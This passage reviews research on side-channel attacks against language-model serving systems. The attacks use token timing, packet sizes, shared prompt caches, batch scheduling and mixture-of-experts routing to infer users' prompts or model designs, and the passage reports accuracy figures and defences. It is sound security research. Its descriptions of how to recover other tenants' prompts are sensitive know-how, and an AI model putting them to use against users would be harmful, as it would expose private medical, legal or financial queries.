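On the ChatGPT website, the researchers combined timing with packet sizes. From a single reply, they could tell medical from programming questions with 79 per cent accuracy for GPT-4 and 82 per cent for GPT-4o, though they used only 40 questions in all. They picked the right language out of ten about half the time. They did not recover private details from either company's service. The classifiers' accuracy on GPT-3.5 fell to chance after about a month and their accuracy on GPT-4 declined gradually, while Claude's timing stayed recognisable throughout the month. An eavesdropper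 would therefore have to keep collecting new examples to keep the classifiers accurate.

### Fifty medical questions

Timing is a noisy way to learn how many tokens each step produced. *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, by Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues at the University of Toronto, uses packet sizes instead. Its headline figures changed between versions, and the figures here come from the fourth.

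One study considered an eavesdropper on a medical chatbot who has a list of 50 possible questions and has already recorded up to 30 replies to each. The eavesdropper observes the encrypted traffic from a new reply and tries to identify the question. Random guessing would be right 2 per cent of the time. The study tested four speculative decoding schemes at different temperatures.

| Scheme | Where the proposed tokens come from | Accuracy at temperature 0.3 | Accuracy at temperature 1.0 |
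|---|---|---|---|
| REST | A datastore of earlier text | 100% | 99.6% |
| BiLD | A smaller model | 95.2% | 63.6% |
| LADE | Phrases that the model itself has generated | 91.6% | 61.2% |
| EAGLE | Extra prediction layers | 77.6% | 24.0% |

The 95.2 per cent figure for BiLD comes from a second list of questions, all of which asked for the symptoms of a disease. On the original, more varied list, accuracy at a temperature of 0.8 was 52 per cent for BiLD, 68 per cent for LADE and 99.6 per cent for REST.

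Accuracy generally falls as the temperature rises. For EAGLE it went from 77.6 per cent at 0.3 to 65.6 at 0.6, 44.8 at 0.8 and 24.0 at 1.0. At higher temperatures, the model words its answer differently each time, so the pattern of accepted tokens is less repeatable. Early measurements cited in *Accelerating PayPal's Commerce Agent with Speculative Decoding* showed that the draft's predictions are also correct less often. Accuracy for REST hardly falls because its patterns are so pronounced. McDonald and Bar Or saw no significant effect of temperature when they looked for a single topic, plausibly because rewording can change the exact pattern without changing the topic.

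The task also gets much harder when the eavesdropper doesn't know the exact questions. When the test questions were paraphrases of those on the list, accuracy at a temperature of 0.8 was at most 18.8 per cent for LADE, 20 for BiLD and 40 for REST. In another test, Wei and colleagues trained the classifier only on questions about 50 common diseases and counted a guess as correct if the disease had similar symptoms to the real one. It succeeded 23 to 36 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for random guessing. For somebody who types a question in their own words, these lower figures are probably a better guide to the risk than the higher ones, which apply to a chatbot with a fixed menu of questions.

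The EAGLE results come from a vLLM server on a cloud GPU, more than 1,500 miles from the user. The researchers compared packet sizes with the signal Carlini and Nasr had used, the gaps between packets. At a temperature of 0.3, sizes gave 77.6 per cent accuracy and timing gave 14.4 per cent. In a simulation of a heavily loaded server, timing accuracy fell to 6.4 per cent, and the researchers report no change for sizes. The simulation drew step times from an assumed distribution instead of adding real users. The size measurement also wasn't entirely independent of timing, because the researchers grouped packets that arrived close together. Still, timing alone looks like a weak way to choose among many questions, though it is good enough for choosing between two.

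This matters for services that already pad their replies. Good padding would leave an eavesdropper with mainly the weaker signal, but it has to hide the number of tokens in each packet as well as the length of each token. When Wei and colleagues made every token the same length, they could still identify prompts with more than 50 per cent accuracy.

REST has a separate leak that a customer, rather than an eavesdropper, can exploit. REST takes its proposals from a datastore, so any tokens it predicts correctly must be in that datastore. A customer can see which tokens arrive in a group and collect them. Wei and colleagues extracted more than 25 tokens per second, and about 200,000 distinct sequences in three hours. Their datastore held 120,000 conversations from a public collection, so the extraction exposed no real secrets, but a company might fill one with its own documents or its users'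 chats. They recommend using only public data, with personal details removed.

### Hiding the steps

Carlini and Nasr propose sending tokens at a constant rate. The server sends one message at a fixed interval, and the message is empty if no token is ready. They report that this stops their attacks completely. With an interval of 10 milliseconds, users would notice essentially no delay, but traffic would grow by 50 to 300 per cent. With an interval of 80 milliseconds, traffic would grow by less than 10 per cent and each token would arrive 4 to 13 milliseconds later. But an 80-millisecond interval allows only 12.5 tokens a second, so a faster model would need a shorter one. The messages also have to be the same size, and an observer can still see the length of the whole reply unless the server keeps sending messages after the reply has ended.

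Wei and colleagues tested defences that alter packet sizes. The table gives their results at a temperature of 0.8 for an eavesdropper who knows the exact questions.

| Defence | LADE | REST | BiLD | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 100% | 49.2% | None |
| Send the tokens of 20 steps together | 9.2% | 52% | 11.2% | Longer waits between pieces of text |
| Add up to 48 bytes of random filler | Near 2% | 27–34% | Near 2% | Five to eight times the payload |
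| Fill every message to 1,024 bytes | 2% | 2% | 2% | 230 times the payload |

The last figure is so high because it counts only the bytes of text. If each message also carries about 150 bytes of wrapping, as Claude's did when Carlini and Nasr measured it, the whole message grows roughly eightfold. That is still a lot of extra data for a company that streams billions of tokens, though little compared with what a video service sends. Wei and colleagues also suggest spreading each step's tokens evenly over the step's duration and carrying any surplus into later steps, but they didn't test this.

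Turning speculation off removes the leak. In the Llama example above, the server would lose about 42 per cent of its throughput when handling one request at a time, but only about 17 per cent when handling 128 at a time. A provider could reasonably accept that loss for medical or legal customers and keep speculation on for everyone else.

### What timing reveals about the model

Token timing also depends on the model that produces the answer. In *LLMs Have Rhythm*, Alhazbi, Hussain and colleagues (2025) used the gaps between tokens to identify 16 small models and 10 proprietary ones from encrypted traffic. Their F1 score was 85 per cent when they tested on a different day from training, 74 per cent across different networks and 71 per cent through a virtual private network. They present the method partly as a way to verify which model a service is running.

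Pouryousef and colleagues identified ten small open models with 97.7 per cent balanced accuracy, but most of that accuracy came from how the server divided the reply into packets. With timing features alone, accuracy was 66.5 per cent. Their classifier could also distinguish two models built on the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, one of which had extra training in science. The fingerprint therefore reflects the whole system, including the model's writing style and how the server sends text, and doesn't directly reveal the architecture. Rewording the prompts cut accuracy from 93.2 to 69.5 per cent. In all these tests the classifier chose from a list of known models, so it would misidentify any model outside the list.

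*Leaky Language Models* (Majidi, Mireshghallah and Taram, 2026) presents LeakyLMs, a set of attacks for inferring a model's design using only the timing of tokens received through a remote service. The attacks indicated that Google serves Gemini 2.5 Flash using speculative decoding, with a draft model that can take in about 128,000 tokens of context, though only Google can confirm this. The paper also estimates the number of layers, the number of attention heads (parallel units within a layer) and the hidden dimension (how many numbers represent each token inside the model). For Llama models, whose designs are public, a nearly correct combination was among the ten best guesses more than 90 per cent of the time, so a rival would still have some work to do to find the exact design.

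The time to first token carries similar information. Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, model it for long prompts as

$$T \approx \alpha + \beta L \ell^2 d,$$

where L is the number of layers, ℓ the length of the prompt, d the hidden dimension, and α and β constants estimated from known models. (This α has nothing to do with the acceptance rate.) On open models with at least three billion parameters, their estimates of depth and total parameter count were off by about 53 per cent on average, assuming an accurate value for d. A 32-layer model might therefore come out as having about 15 layers or 49.

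Ellis and colleagues obtained d from the probabilities that some services report for each output token, with an average error of 23 per cent across 32 models. This typically took about 400 billion tokens per model, which would cost 400,000 dollars at a dollar per million. The timing part needed only 10 million tokens, but it works less well on small models, and they did not test it across varied serving environments.

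None of this timing work recovered weights. The formula above contains the model's dimensions but not its weights, because multiplying two matrices of a given size takes nearly the same time whatever their values. The dimensions may help a competitor plan a model, but they aren't enough to run the original. Ellis and colleagues describe an earlier attack that recovered the final layer of some models, up to a rotation of its coordinates. Instead of timing, it used token probabilities and a setting that let customers alter them, and providers have since restricted access to both.

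## Shared prompt caches in controlled experiments

The eavesdroppers described so far watched other people's traffic. When a server shares its prefix cache between tenants, a tenant can learn about other people's prompts from their own traffic alone. If the first token of a response arrives early, that suggests someone else has sent a prompt with the same opening.

### How much time a hit saves

Song, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *The Early Bird Catches the Leak*, estimated how much time a hit saves on an A100, a GPU widely used in data centres. For each token, prefill needs about two arithmetic operations per parameter of the model. The A100 can perform at most 312 trillion operations a second, so with a 7-billion-parameter model each uncached token takes at least

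$$\frac{2 \times 7 \times 10^{9}}{312 \times 10^{12}\ \text{per second}} \approx 0.045\ \text{milliseconds}.$$

For a cached token, the GPU only loads about half a megabyte of keys and values, which takes roughly 0.00035 milliseconds. Reusing a thousand cached tokens saves 45 milliseconds, or ten times that with a 70-billion-parameter model.

Servers share caches between customers because different people send a lot of the same text, such as an application's standing instructions. In one collection of ChatGPT conversations, *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) found a reuse rate of 25 per cent between users and 7 per cent within a single user's requests. Giving each user a separate cache increased the time to the first token by 8 to 39 per cent on a 70-billion-parameter model. Several commercial providers shared caches between customers in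 2024, according to an audit that Zhou and colleagues summarise.

### Checking for a known text

Merely confirming that a known text is in the cache can be valuable. Song and colleagues give the example of a law firm whose uploads could reveal that it is working on a merger.

In one experiment, researchers built a document summariser on DeepSeek's commercial API that handled every user's files through a single account, as such applications typically do. One user uploaded documents of about 12,000 to 24,000 tokens, and another tried to work out which of 200 known documents were among them. The second user's accuracy averaged 89 per cent, with a false positive rate of 5 per cent. The first user had uploaded half of the 200 documents. If the first user had uploaded only one, the same false positive rate would have produced about ten false alarms.

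On their own server running the open-source engine SGLang, the researchers could detect a match of just one extra token. A single measurement detected 88 per cent of cache hits, with a false positive rate of 10 per cent. Combining ten measurements raised detection to 99 per cent and cut false positives to 0.3 per cent.

### Rebuilding a prompt

Rebuilding an unknown prompt takes many such checks. Wrong guesses use up requests. They also take up space in the cache, so the server may discard the target before the observer finishes.

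Song and colleagues tried to recover 200 system prompts from a chatbot on a local network. They needed about 111 requests per recovered token. Their reported success rate of 89 per cent is for individual tokens, not whole prompts. The longest recovered text had 81 tokens, but the best hundred results averaged fewer than 12. Any request to the chatbot put its system prompt back into the cache, so the entry never had to survive for long. An observer trying to recover a private message wouldn't have that advantage.

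PromptPeek, an attack that Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) presented in *I Know What You Asked*, uses the order in which the server answers requests instead of the delay. By default, SGLang first serves the waiting request with the longest match in the cache, so it answers a correct guess before incorrect ones. This difference in order is easier to notice than a delay of a fraction of a millisecond. The researchers ran a 13-billion-parameter Llama model on one A100 and reported average success rates of 95 per cent with no background knowledge, 98 per cent for recovering a template when the observer knew the user's input, and 99 per cent for recovering the input when the observer knew the template.

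All three figures count partial recoveries as successes. With no background knowledge, the observer fully recovered 56 of 180 prompts from an online marketplace, partly recovered 102 and recovered nothing from 22. This took an average of 4,843 guesses per prompt. An observer who knew the template fully recovered the user's entries in 170 of the 180. In one case, the observer found the gender, age, weight and height that a user had entered into a fitness template in 60 guesses. Most tokens took fewer than ten guesses, but rare words took many more. The first part of "Frankish" took 4,093 guesses without background knowledge and 24 with it.

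These counts come from tests with a single user and exclude the attack's filler requests. When Wu and colleagues simulated more users, the length of the recovered text held steady up to about 200 users and then fell, because other users' requests pushed the target out of memory. At the rate they assumed, 200 users together send less than one request a second. On a public cloud, the observer's requests may also go to a different machine from the victim's, a problem the researchers left for future work.

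Zheng, Han and colleagues (2024), in *InputSnatch*, set the observer limits like those of a commercial service: five minutes, 5,000 requests a minute and a cache of 250,000 tokens. The target was a medical consultation form with six fields in a fixed order, which a 70-billion-parameter model processed on a vLLM server. The best method found the disease in 62 per cent of cases, while the best result for the whole form was 12.5 per cent. Random guesses drawn from a public medical dataset found the disease in 45.5 per cent of cases, so much of the success came from many patients having the same few diseases.

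Without the limits, the best result for the whole form rose to 49 per cent, but it took an average of half a million attempts and nearly 22 hours, far longer than OpenAI or Anthropic kept cache entries at the time. Zheng and colleagues point out that the observer doesn't learn whose form it was. A prompt that contains a name or an account number would reveal this.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argued in *OptiLeak* that such studies had underestimated the danger because their observers guessed inefficiently. *OptiLeak* assumes an observer who knows the victim's field, such as a staff member at a hospital with its own shared model. Its results table gives the average number of requests per token, in every case for a small guessing model with 3 billion parameters and an SGLang server.

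| Prompts | No special training | Trained on similar text | Trained on a related medical dataset | Trained on financial text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medical exam questions) | 42 | 22 | 30 | 52 |
| PubMedQA (medical research questions) | 629 | 209 | 484 | 967 |
| FinanceBench (financial questions) | 241 | 19 | Not reported | As for similar text |

For financial questions, training on the right subject cut the number of requests by a factor of 12.5. With a limit of 1,000 requests per prompt, it raised the success rate from 2 to 90 per cent. Training probably helped much more with the financial questions than with the medical ones because the financial questions closely resemble one another. Training on the wrong subject made the attack worse than no training at all. The number of requests an attack needs is therefore not a fixed safety margin, and it may be quite small where many people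 ask similar questions about a known subject.

### Caches that match by meaning

Some applications put a semantic cache in front of the model. It stores whole answers and returns one when a new question is similar enough in meaning to an earlier one. A cache hit skips the model, so the answer arrives within milliseconds instead of seconds. Zheng and colleagues could tell hits from misses every time in GPTCache, an open-source semantic cache. A hit is hard to interpret, however, because it shows only that somebody asked something similar.

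Song and colleagues tested whether an observer could learn that a user had asked about a particular person with a particular illness, such as Alice and heart disease. The observer detected 81.4 per cent of these requests with one attempt and 95.4 per cent with five. The false positive rate averaged about 5 per cent, but half of the comparison requests were unrelated to the subject. The observer was most often wrong about the illness, arguably the most sensitive detail. When the user had asked about Alice and a different illness, the observer wrongly answered yes in 12 to 15 per cent of cases.

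Zheng and colleagues' observer searched for anything that matched a stored legal question, without starting from a specific question. Success ranged from 43 per cent for questions about infringement to 100 per cent for questions about traffic accidents. Each figure is based on about 30 questions written by GPT-4.

### Models that keep a recurrent state

Hybrid models such as Qwen3.5 and Nemotron 3 Super use a KV cache in only some of their layers. The other layers keep a recurrent state, a block of numbers whose size doesn't grow with the conversation. Every token changes the state, so it mixes information from the whole text and no entry belongs to a particular word. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied how much of a private conversation an observer could still infer. The observer either saw a small part of the state, as might happen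 when a server moves it between machines, or measured power, rather than using cache timing.

In a 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, less than 0.2 per cent of the state was enough to identify which of four private conditions a user had, with 84 to 89 per cent accuracy. After 24 more turns on public topics, accuracy was still 42 per cent, compared with 21 per cent for matched conversations without that secret. Deleting a secret from the visible prompt therefore doesn't necessarily remove it from the state. Fu and colleagues recommend that servers protect the state as they would the prompt, and clear or recompute it between sessions.

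The power measurements gave a weaker result. On a partitioned A100, the researchers used an ordinary account that could read the whole GPU's power draw to estimate the ages of 60 synthetic authors. Their average error was 9.6 years, compared with 11.3 years from always guessing the median age. This small improvement took more than seven hours of repeated requests to a service the researchers had built themselves.

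### The same signal on a busy server

Most of the cache experiments ran on machines with little other load. Abu Bakar (2026), in *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels*, measured the prefix-cache signal on a vLLM server while real users were sending it requests. The server ran an 8-billion-parameter model on a single NVIDIA GB10. Abu Bakar timed pairs of requests, one before their text was cached and one after, and added artificial background load in steps.

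The main measure was Cohen's d, which compares the average time that a hit saves with how much the delays vary anyway:

$$d = \frac{\text{mean delay on a miss} - \text{mean delay on a hit}}{\text{typical spread of the delays}}.$$

The statistic d measures the difference in response time between cache hits and misses. It is 0 when they take equally long on average, and a larger d means that the two groups overlap less. With no added load, d was 0.78. It fell to 0.21 with two background workers sending requests, then to 0.14 with four and 0.08 with eight, but the drops after two workers were too small to distinguish from chance. When a cached request was paired with an uncached one, the cached request was faster 79 per cent of the time with no added load and 63 per cent with two workers, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

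The cache was still working, since the server's counters continued to record hits. According to Abu Bakar, a hit still saves about as much time as before, but waiting times vary so much that they hide the saving. In a larger experiment with 120 runs, the signal was weakest at an intermediate load and recovered slightly when the load was almost constant. An observer who timed nine pairs and went with the majority would be right about 90 per cent of the time with no added load, 70 per cent under constant load and 56 per cent at the intermediate load.

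The exact figures depend heavily on circumstances. Real users kept this server busy even without added load, and d in that condition ranged from 0.25 to 1.13 across experiments. The lowest value was nearly as low as the one with two workers in the experiment above. Abu Bakar saw the same collapse on a vLLM server that spread the model over two GPUs, where d fell from 3.42 to 0.51. Two small trials on SGLang were inconclusive. In both, d rose slightly under load, but the change was not statistically significant, and SGLang shared its hardware with the busy vLLM server, so there was no quiet baseline. It therefore remains unclear how load affects timing on SGLang, the engine that Song and colleagues used. PromptPeek depends on the order of the answers, so these delay measurements are of little use in assessing it.

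Sun and Xiao's near-perfect results on a half-loaded server suggest the opposite. The length of the cached text, the hardware or the way the observer combined measurements could explain the difference, and no study has yet varied all three.

Abu Bakar warns against treating contention as a defence. The operator doesn't control it, and an observer can repeat the measurement or wait for a period of low demand, when contention may disappear. Adding artificial load would slow the service for everyone. The dependable remedy is to stop tenants who don't trust each other from sharing cache entries.

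A test on a quiet machine can thus establish that the software leaks and how clear the signal may be under favourable conditions. It does not reliably indicate how often an attack would succeed under ordinary load, especially if the attack has to detect savings of a fraction of a millisecond hundreds of times before the cache entry disappears. Attacks on long documents are less affected. Song and colleagues estimate that a hit on 12,000 tokens saves more than half a second even with a 7-billion-parameter model, and their document test worked over the internet on a commercial service whose load they did not control.

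## Batching and scheduling

Other users' requests can hide the timing of a cache hit because a server processes many users' requests together in the same steps. Each user waits for the combined work in a step to finish, so the speed of one user's answer depends on the size of other users' requests and, under some conditions, on their content.

### How neighbours slow one another down

Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMVisor*, modelled the duration of a step on vLLM servers as

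$$T = w_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left( w_1 n_i + w_2 h_i + w_3 n_i^2 + w_4 N \right) ,$$

where N is the number of requests in the step, n_i is the number of tokens that request i processes, and h_i is the number of earlier tokens whose keys and values the GPU has to load for it. The researchers estimated the weights w_0 to w_4 from short test runs. In decode every request processes just one token, so the duration depends mainly on how many requests there are and how much text each one carries behind it. This formula explained more than 97 per cent of the variation in decode times on every model and GPU they tried. A simpler method that only counted tokens explained as little as 78 per cent.

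Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, measured how much other requests in a batch slow a single user's request. Their test request had a 10,000-token context and took 8.01 milliseconds per output token when run alone. Adding a request with a 128,000-token context to the batch raised this to 11.08 milliseconds, an increase of 38.3 per cent. With two such requests, it rose to 14.39 milliseconds, 79.7 per cent above the original. Each long request added a little over 3 milliseconds per token because the GPU reads every request's KV cache in every step.

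Requests of ordinary length slow others on the same server much less. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a test in which 40 short requests shared a server with eight requests of 800 tokens. The median slowdown for the short requests was only 2 to 7 per cent. The eight longer requests total about 6,400 tokens, a twentieth of one 128,000-token context, so the two results are compatible.

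Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, found that continuous batching protects the start of an answer better than its pace. When half to three quarters of the requests on their server produced unusually long outputs, other users' time to first token rose by only 3 to 5.7 per cent. Their time per token rose by about 7 per cent. Profiling showed that the part of each step that reads the KV cache took longer as the cache filled up, while the arithmetic-heavy parts stayed the same. The duration of a decode step was roughly

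$$T \approx a\,\frac{F}{\text{memory bandwidth}} + b ,$$

where F is the amount of KV cache in use across all running requests, and a and b are constants for a given model and machine. The pace of a tenant's own answer is therefore a rough gauge of how full the server's memory is. It indicates how much text everybody has in progress, but not whose text or what it contains.

New prompts cause sharper delays. *Decode-Latency Feedback Prefill* (2026) explains that if the engine mixes prefill and decode in one step, a long prompt delays the next token of every answer in progress, even when no requests are queued. Engines reduce this delay by splitting long prompts into chunks, and large providers can run prefill and decode on separate machines. Speculative decoding has a similar problem. *WISP* (2026) found that when a server checks several users' proposed tokens together, the requests with the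 most text to check delay the others.

### What a queue gives away

A shared queue leaks information even if the jobs in it never run together. *Quantifying the Information Leakage in Timing Side Channels in Deterministic Work-Conserving Schedulers* (Gong and Kiyavash, 2014) studies two users who send equal-sized jobs to one server. One user uses the delays to their own jobs to try to work out when the other sends theirs. A work-conserving scheduler never idles while a job is waiting, which keeps delays as short as possible.

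When two users share a first-come-first-served scheduler, one can provably learn the other's entire pattern of arrivals as the other's request rate approaches zero. Under the same condition, every work-conserving scheduler that follows fixed rules reveals at least half of the pattern. Giving each user reserved time slots removes the leak completely, but the server then sits idle whenever a slot's owner has nothing to run. A model server has many users and jobs of very different sizes, so its queue is much harder to read than the one in the proof. The proof also covers only the leak of when a user was active.

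### One hit moves the whole queue

Sun and Xiao showed that a queue can also reveal what somebody sent. They examined ten schedulers used in mainstream serving engines in October 2026. All of them worked in steps, admitted requests in order of arrival by default and were work-conserving. With such a scheduler, a cache hit shortens the wait of every request behind it, much as one cancelled appointment moves everybody in a waiting room forward. If the request with the hit runs alone in its step, then every request j behind it satisfies

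$$T_j^{\text{miss}} - T_j^{\text{hit}} = s ,$$

where s is the time that the hit saves. This holds until the engine next runs out of work. The requests do not divide the saving among themselves. In the experiment with a 1,024-token hit on an idle engine, each of the 16 queued requests finished the full 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier, instead of about 4 milliseconds each.

Steps can also magnify a tiny saving. In another test, the hit covered only 16 tokens, just enough to let queued requests finish one step sooner. Seven of the eight requests behind the hit finished 156 to 162 milliseconds earlier, and the other finished about 30 milliseconds earlier. The timing of the request with the hit hardly changed. An observer who timed only that request had an advantage of 0.07, compared with 0.987 for one who timed the others. Hits of 256 to 4,096 tokens also sped up answers already in progress, whose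 next six tokens arrived 8 to 279 milliseconds sooner.

Sun and Xiao tested whether the signal persists under real demand by replaying a 2023 record of conversations from Microsoft's Azure cloud on one vLLM server. In their first run, the advantage for a 256-token text was only 0.50 on an idle server, which they traced to a flaw in the measurement. They corrected the design and ran the experiment again, then repeated it with every setting fixed in advance. In both later runs, the advantage was between 0.98 and 1.00 for texts of 256, 1,024 and 4,096 tokens at loads up to half of the server's capacity. Each figure comes from a few dozen trials, so the true value could be around 0.94. A second record of traffic, mostly short API calls, gave the same range.

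These runs largely resolve the apparent conflict with Abu Bakar's finding that background load hides cache hits. Sun and Xiao also directly timed the request that hit the cache. For a 1,024-token text at a quarter and half of capacity, this gave an advantage between −0.03 and 0.19, which is close to guessing. In one run, a hit typically saved 1 to 16 milliseconds, while other factors made delays vary by 43 to 91 milliseconds. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) likewise found that queueing and batching delays hide the difference between hits and misses as the request rate rises. The queued requests still reveal the hit because the observer looks at which step they finish in, which does not depend on how long each step takes.

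### Conditions, and where the effect fades

The observer needs a few ordinary accounts and must know the exact text to test for. The measurement also requires that no other request arrives during a short window around it, that no request jumps the queue, and that the server has room to spare and still has the text in its cache. In the later runs, the observer was right in 1,919 of the 1,931 trials that met all the conditions Sun and Xiao could check.

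The last condition fails most often on a busy server. At three quarters of capacity, the advantage fell to between 0.66 and 0.98. At that load, the server had discarded the text in 26 to 32 per cent of trials when its cache was 94 per cent full, and in 2 to 11 per cent when the cache was about half full. At 90 per cent of capacity and above, the observer's own requests helped to overload the server. If a provider guaranteed to keep cache entries for a set time, the observer could rely on the text still being in the cache during that time.

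Larger deployments gave mixed results. The table shows the advantage from single measurements.

| Deployment | Length of text | At a quarter of capacity | At half of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two servers, requests go to the one that holds the text | 1,024 tokens | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Four servers, same routing | 1,024 tokens | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Four servers, same routing | 4,096 tokens | 0.90 | 0.98 |
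| Four servers, requests go to each in turn | 1,024 tokens | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| One H100, a faster GPU | 4,096 tokens | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| A 70-billion-parameter model on two GPUs | 4,096 tokens | 0.98 | 0.44 |

Sending requests to each server in turn nearly destroys the signal, because the observer usually reaches a server that has never seen the text. Honest customers miss the cache for the same reason, so the provider also loses most of the benefit of sharing the cache. For the 70-billion-parameter model at half load, the observer's own requests filled the memory and often pushed out the text they were meant to detect. Servers that can process more tokens per step also hide short texts better. On one GPU with four times the usual token budget, the observer's advantage for 1,024 tokens was at most 0.45.

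The observer's distance from the server may also matter. When the observer was on another machine, with an encrypting gateway in between, the advantage was still 0.88 to 0.98, but the false positive rate rose from 0.13 per cent to between 2.5 and 2.9 per cent. At that rate, if one candidate text in a hundred is in the cache, fewer than a third of the observer's positive answers would be correct. All these results come from Sun and Xiao's own servers, and they did not measure connections over the wider internet. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Isonomy*, tested three commercial services and found no sign that one customer's requests reveal the work done for another customer.

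### Why any visible benefit is also a signal

An obvious defence is to delay a response that hits the cache until it looks like a miss. Sun and Xiao tested a perfect version, in which the delayed response was indistinguishable from a miss. An observer who timed the requests queued behind it still had an advantage of 0.96 to 0.99, because the server had finished its work on the hit early.

They therefore ask for a stronger property, which computer scientists have called noninterference since the 1980s. Everything that other tenants can observe from then on must look the same whether or not the text was in the cache. This includes the arrival time of every token, the words of each answer, token counts, bills and refusals. To allow for a small leak, let V be the complete record of what a group of observers sees, and let V′ be the record they would see if one account's shared texts were replaced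 by random text of the same length. The system meets the standard at level ε if

$$\mathrm{TV}(V, V') \le \varepsilon .$$

TV is the total variation distance, the largest advantage any method could have in telling the two records apart. The inequality has to hold for every account and every mix of traffic, including an otherwise idle server, because an observer can wait until there is little other traffic.

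This standard limits what customers can gain from a shared cache. A tenant experiences the service only through its own responses and bills. If its responses come faster when someone else has sent the same text, a faster response is evidence that someone has, and the provider can hide that evidence only by removing the speedup.

The theorem makes this precise. Suppose that k other accounts have sent or hold a certain text, and that replacing this text in any one account's requests changes what a tenant can observe by at most ε. Replace it in the first account's requests, then in the second's, and so on. After k replacements no other account has the text, and the tenant's observations have changed by at most kε in total. Now take any benefit u that varies within a range R, such as the reduction in waiting time up to some maximum. Its average can change by at most

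$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}[u(V)] - \mathbb{E}[u(V')]\,\right| \le R\,k\,\varepsilon ,$$

where V is now the tenant's own record and V′ is its record after all k replacements. For example, if waits never exceed 10 seconds, ε is 0.001 and five other accounts hold the text, the tenant saves at most 50 milliseconds on average. If ε is zero, it saves nothing. The bound loosens as more accounts share the text. With 1,000 accounts it allows the full 10 seconds, so it constrains the sharing of a rare contract far more than the sharing of a popular application's standing instructions.

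The proof holds however the provider uses customers' identities, even if the observer controls no one else's traffic. It assumes that the tenant stays within the provider's rate limits and that the duration of a step does not depend on the words in it. It also assumes that the accounts whose text is at stake do not reveal it by other means, so the length of their answers must be fixed and their later requests must not depend on what the answers say. Real users often violate this last condition because they choose their next question after reading the previous answer, and that leak would exist even if every account had its own cache.

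Zero leakage is possible in principle on a single server. The engine runs alongside a simulated scheduler that treats every cache hit on another tenant's text as a miss, and it releases each answer when the simulation would have. Answers must also be free of the small rounding differences caused by different batches. Tenants gain no speed from hits on other tenants' text, and the provider keeps the saved GPU time. But the provider does not know exactly how long the skipped work would have taken, so it has to lengthen steps to be safe. Sun and Xiao estimate that on a fully loaded server, these pauses cancel the time saved by one 1,024-token hit within 0.4 to 50 seconds, and they continue whether or not more hits occur.

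### Models that route tokens by content

Mixture-of-experts models break the assumption about step times, so Sun and Xiao's theorems do not cover them. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. DeepSeek-V2 Lite, for instance, uses 6 of 64 experts per token, which reduces computation by 85 per cent according to *MoEcho* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2025). The router's choice depends on the token and its context, so two prompts of equal length can give the same expert different amounts of work.

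When a provider spreads the experts over several GPUs, a layer finishes only when the busiest GPU does. *A Per-Step Load-Balancing Engine for Expert-Parallel MoE Serving* (2026) measured this imbalance on a Qwen3 model with 128 experts. The average GPU had 42 per cent as much work as the busiest one in a group of 16, and 24 per cent in a group of 64. The imbalance changed at every decode step. One user's text can therefore affect how long everyone waits, even without a shared cache. Sun and Xiao's measurement still worked on a mixture-of-experts model, DeepSeek-V2 Lite, with all the experts on a single GPU. The advantage was 0.95 to 1.00 at up to half of capacity.

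The choice of experts also reveals information about a prompt. Ding and colleagues recorded which experts a model used for prompts about different illnesses. Of its 1,664 experts, 353 had clearly different workloads for prompts about the common cold and prompts about haemophilia. For liver and colon cancer, which are more alike, the number was 85. They also inferred patients' private details from healthcare records with a success rate of 99.8 per cent, but this required a spying program on the same machine, which is access a remote customer does not have. *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, published in 2026, recommends that operators treat routing records as sensitive. Engineers' load-balancing logs would then need the same protection as the conversations.

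Expert-choice routing in mixture-of-experts models lets one user's text alter another user's answer. Each expert picks a limited number of tokens from the whole batch and skips the rest, so tokens from different users compete for places. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) showed in *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* that an attacker who shares a batch with a victim can use this competition to recover the victim's message from changes in the attacker's own output. They fully recovered 996 of 1,000 common English words.

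The conditions strongly favoured the attacker. Yona and colleagues used only the first two layers of Mixtral, an open model, and replaced its normal routing with expert-choice routing. They also reduced the router's precision, which made the leak easier to trigger. The attacker had a copy of the model, decided where each request went in the batch and could have the victim's message processed repeatedly. Every message was a single word, spelled out letter by letter. The computation grows exponentially with the number of layers and experts, and the researchers call the attack infeasible against real systems at present. They suspect that other routing methods have similar weaknesses if one user's tokens can affect what happens to another's. They mainly recommend keeping different users' data independent within a batch. Adding randomness to the routing or to the order of requests would also disrupt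 the attack.

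## Audits of commercial services

Audits can show whether the caches and queues in commercial services behave like those in the laboratory. The auditor can only send requests and study what comes back, without knowing how busy the service is or which machine will answer.

### Seventeen services in autumn 2024

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 services in September and October 2024 by comparing two sets of response times from each. One set came from prompts that began with text the researchers had just sent, from the same account or another one, so the service might have cached it. The other came from random prompts that nobody could have sent before. The two sets should look alike if the service doesn't cache prompts or doesn't share its cache between the accounts used.

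To compare the sets, the researchers used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative curves:

$$D = \max_t \left[ F_{\text{hit}}(t) - F_{\text{miss}}(t) \right].$$

Here F_hit(t) is the share of possible hits that came back within time t, and F_miss(t) is the same share for the certain misses. If 70 per cent of the possible hits arrive within 400 milliseconds and only 20 per cent of the misses do, D is at least 0.5. If an observer calls a text "cached" whenever the reply arrives before a cutoff, F_hit is the true positive rate and F_miss is the false positive rate, so D is the observer's measured advantage at the best cutoff.

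The researchers reported caching only if a gap that large would have had a probability below one in a hundred million without caching. This threshold is extremely strict, but a positive result would be a public finding that a named company leaks information about its customers. The threshold kept the chance of any false finding in the whole audit below one in a million.

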